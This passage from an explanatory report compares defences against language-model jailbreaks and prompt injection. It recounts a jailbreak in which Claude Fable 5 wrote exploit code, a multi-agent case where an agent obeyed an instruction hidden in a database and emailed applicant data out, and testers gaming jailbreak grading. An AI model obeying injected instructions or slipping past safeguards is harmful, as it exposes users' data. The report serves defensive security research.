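Cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that security improved. The last row is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had been as weak as the one in the first row, and attempts were independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. For the system in the third row, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

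A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may still give the attacker a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising techniques to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of caution

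A reported jailbreak played a part in the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government issued its order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also linked the order to Amazon's finding, relying partly on a source at Anthropic.

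Anthropic reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the service sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic trains Fable's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifiers is likely to obtain something harmless. Anthropic also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt its relationship with them.

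### Five jailbreak defences compared

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured each by its defence success rate:

defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α

Here α is the attack success rate without the defence, and α_d is the rate with it. If a defence reduces attack success from 80% to 20%, its score is 75%. The scores in this table are simple averages of the published results for the 13 attacks.

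| Defence | How it works | Score on Mistral | Score on Llama | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the model's representation of the request before it answers | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
| CircuitBreaker | Retrains the model | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | Uses a separate model to check for unsafe content | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | Uses a second model to rewrite the answer | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |
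| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |

SelfReminder's results differ most between the models. Xu and colleagues think the written reminder helped Mistral less because its safety training was weaker. Hidden State Guard had the best averages but was much less effective against two attacks. It scored 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama against one that builds up over several turns, and 20% and 49% against one that translates the request into other languages.

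The researchers also tested the defences on mathematics, logic and question-answering tasks. The filters and the reminder had little or no effect on accuracy, while Aligner sometimes rewrote correct answers into wrong ones. These tasks don't resemble harmful requests, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. None of the five defences tracks who supplied an instruction, which is the main problem in prompt injection.

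### Marking untrusted text

Defences against injection can act on the model, on the text it reads or on the software around it, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Training on the instruction hierarchy acts on the model. Several cheaper methods act on the text:

- **Spotlighting** marks or encodes untrusted text so that its source stands out.
- **Sandwich prompting** repeats the user's task after the untrusted text.
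- **Filtering** uses another model to remove anything in the text that looks like an attacker's instruction.

These methods are easy to add to an existing application, but they depend on what the models have learned, so they can't guarantee that an injected instruction will fail. Ye and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues both found that models do not reliably go by genuine role markers, so extra markings may not always work.

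The usual test environment for these defences comes from *AgentDojo* (2024) and has 97 tasks for an assistant with tools and 629 security tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used it to measure how often GPT-4o completed the user's task when an injected instruction was present. GPT-4o did so 60.9% of the time with no defence, 66.2% with spotlighting and 69.9% when the application repeated the user's request. The figure fell to 32.0% with an injection detector.

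Repeating the request may have helped by bringing the model back to the user's task. The detector probably blocked material that the assistant needed, much as an over-refusing model rejects harmless requests. These figures measure usefulness, not security, because an assistant can complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's instruction.

### Limiting tools and separating plans from data

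A developer can also limit the damage by removing tools that an assistant does not need. If a bookshop's assistant only summarises reviews and has no email tool, no review can make it send an email, whatever the model misunderstands. But an assistant that answers a user's mail must be able to read and send messages, so the developer needs a finer limit.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the tools but prevents untrusted text from choosing how the assistant uses them. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague:

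1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The program stores the result without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and can check every tool call against a security policy.

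If the notes contain an instruction to email the sales figures to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it in its output, but it cannot send anything. The program contains no such step, and the notes cannot add one. The assistant can take only the actions allowed by a plan made from trusted information, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows.

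An attacker can also affect the data used in a legitimate step. For example, if the plan takes the recipient's address from the notes, the attacker could put a different address there. The security policy then blocks private data from going to anyone who has no right to see it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for systems with several agents working together. In their version, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately.

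The protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this instruction as data. But the agent in charge then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned and sent the extra email.

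Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which reduced attack success to 0.0%. The new version completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models they tested. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so the figures do not measure how well policies stop attacks that alter data within a legitimate plan.

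Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to fit into this design because they normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A quarantined model reads the screenshots, and the system stops if a separate check detects an attack.

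### Using each defence against the other attack

CaMeL does almost nothing to stop a user from getting forbidden instructions for making a weapon. It treats the user's request as trusted, and the model can answer from what it learned in training, without using any tools. The answer itself is harmful, so the software has no later action to block.

Permission limits help more when a jailbreak causes harm through a tool. In the bookshop example, a customer gets past a trained refusal and obtains other customers' addresses. If the assistant could look up only that customer's own orders, the jailbreak would still defeat the refusal but would expose no one else's address.

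A classifier for harmful content, by contrast, can miss a prompt injection because the injected text looks harmless. The instruction hidden in the applicant database was to send a summary to an email address, which looks like ordinary office work and fits no category in a constitution about chemical weapons. A constitution that covered many more subjects would have the same problem, because only the source of the instruction makes the email an attack. This is an inference from how the classifiers work, and the tests of Constitutional Classifiers described above did not measure it.

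Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it gives the model no reason to refuse an injected instruction to send a routine email. It can help if the injected instruction is openly harmful, because the model may refuse no matter who seems to be asking.

Some injections need a content check as well as a limit on actions. In the meeting example, text in the notes could make the quarantined model write insults or false claims into the summary. The program would still send the summary to the right person, so CaMeL would have protected the sequence of actions but not the summary's content. An output classifier might catch the insults but would be less likely to catch a false sales figure.

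| Defence | A user seeks weapons instructions | An email asks the assistant to forward sales figures | A review tries to put insults into a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps | Little help | Helps |
| Harmful-content classifier | Helps | Little help | Helps |
| Marking untrusted text | No help | Helps, without a guarantee | Helps, without a guarantee |
| Limiting tools | No help | Helps if the assistant can do without the tool | No help |
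| CaMeL | No help | Strong protection | Little help |

Some of the underlying methods work against both attacks. Anthropic uses probes to detect harmful exchanges and also to flag injected instructions. But a probe detects what it was trained to detect, so a developer who wants protection from both attacks has to train and test for each.

### How testers count a success

Whether a jailbreak has succeeded is partly subjective, because someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful enough. Xu and colleagues compared the attack success rates produced by several automated judges with those produced by human reviewers. The rate from a judge that combined several cooperating models differed from the human rate by 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard's differed by 8.33 points, and that of a single model giving yes-or-no verdicts differed by 11.66. An error of 11.66 points could make a true success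 rate of 20% appear as about 8% or 32%.

Llama Guard was 47 times faster than the group of models and used about one eighteenth as many tokens, which gives researchers running large tests a reason to accept the extra error. Some judges relied too much on superficial signs, such as an agreeable opening, or misjudged harmful content in a fictional setting. Even a small difference in the overall rate can hide mistakes, because false successes may cancel out successes that the judge missed.

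Measured success also depends on how much detail an answer must contain to count. In the attacks on Anthropic's prototype, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when Sharma and colleagues required half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. When they required similar detail, no report contained more than five. They found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, either by asking a more innocent version of the question or by drawing out very long answers that happened to match many items on the marking list.

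Testers can often measure injection more directly, by checking whether the assistant carried out the injected task. But a low success rate for attacks may mean only that the assistant is not very capable. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), injections against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 4.2% of the time on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, but the model completed the user's own task only 24.9% of the time. Further training reduced attack success to 0.9% and raised task completion to 31.8%. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than either figure alone. The tests can also be unfair to a defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test in which the injected text had replaced the details of a bill the user wanted to pay, so no assistant could have completed the task.

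A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks may fail when attackers adapt to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warns of this for prompt-based and fine-tuned defences against injection, and Cunningham and colleagues warn of it for defences against jailbreaks.

The same success rate can also mean very different levels of danger. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.6%. An attacker who sends injected emails may need only one to work. At a success rate of 0.2%, a thousand independent attempts would give about an 86% chance of at least one success.

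Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion fits prompt injection poorly. An email that gets an assistant to forward a confidential contract gives the attacker no new technical ability, and the damage depends on what the assistant can access.
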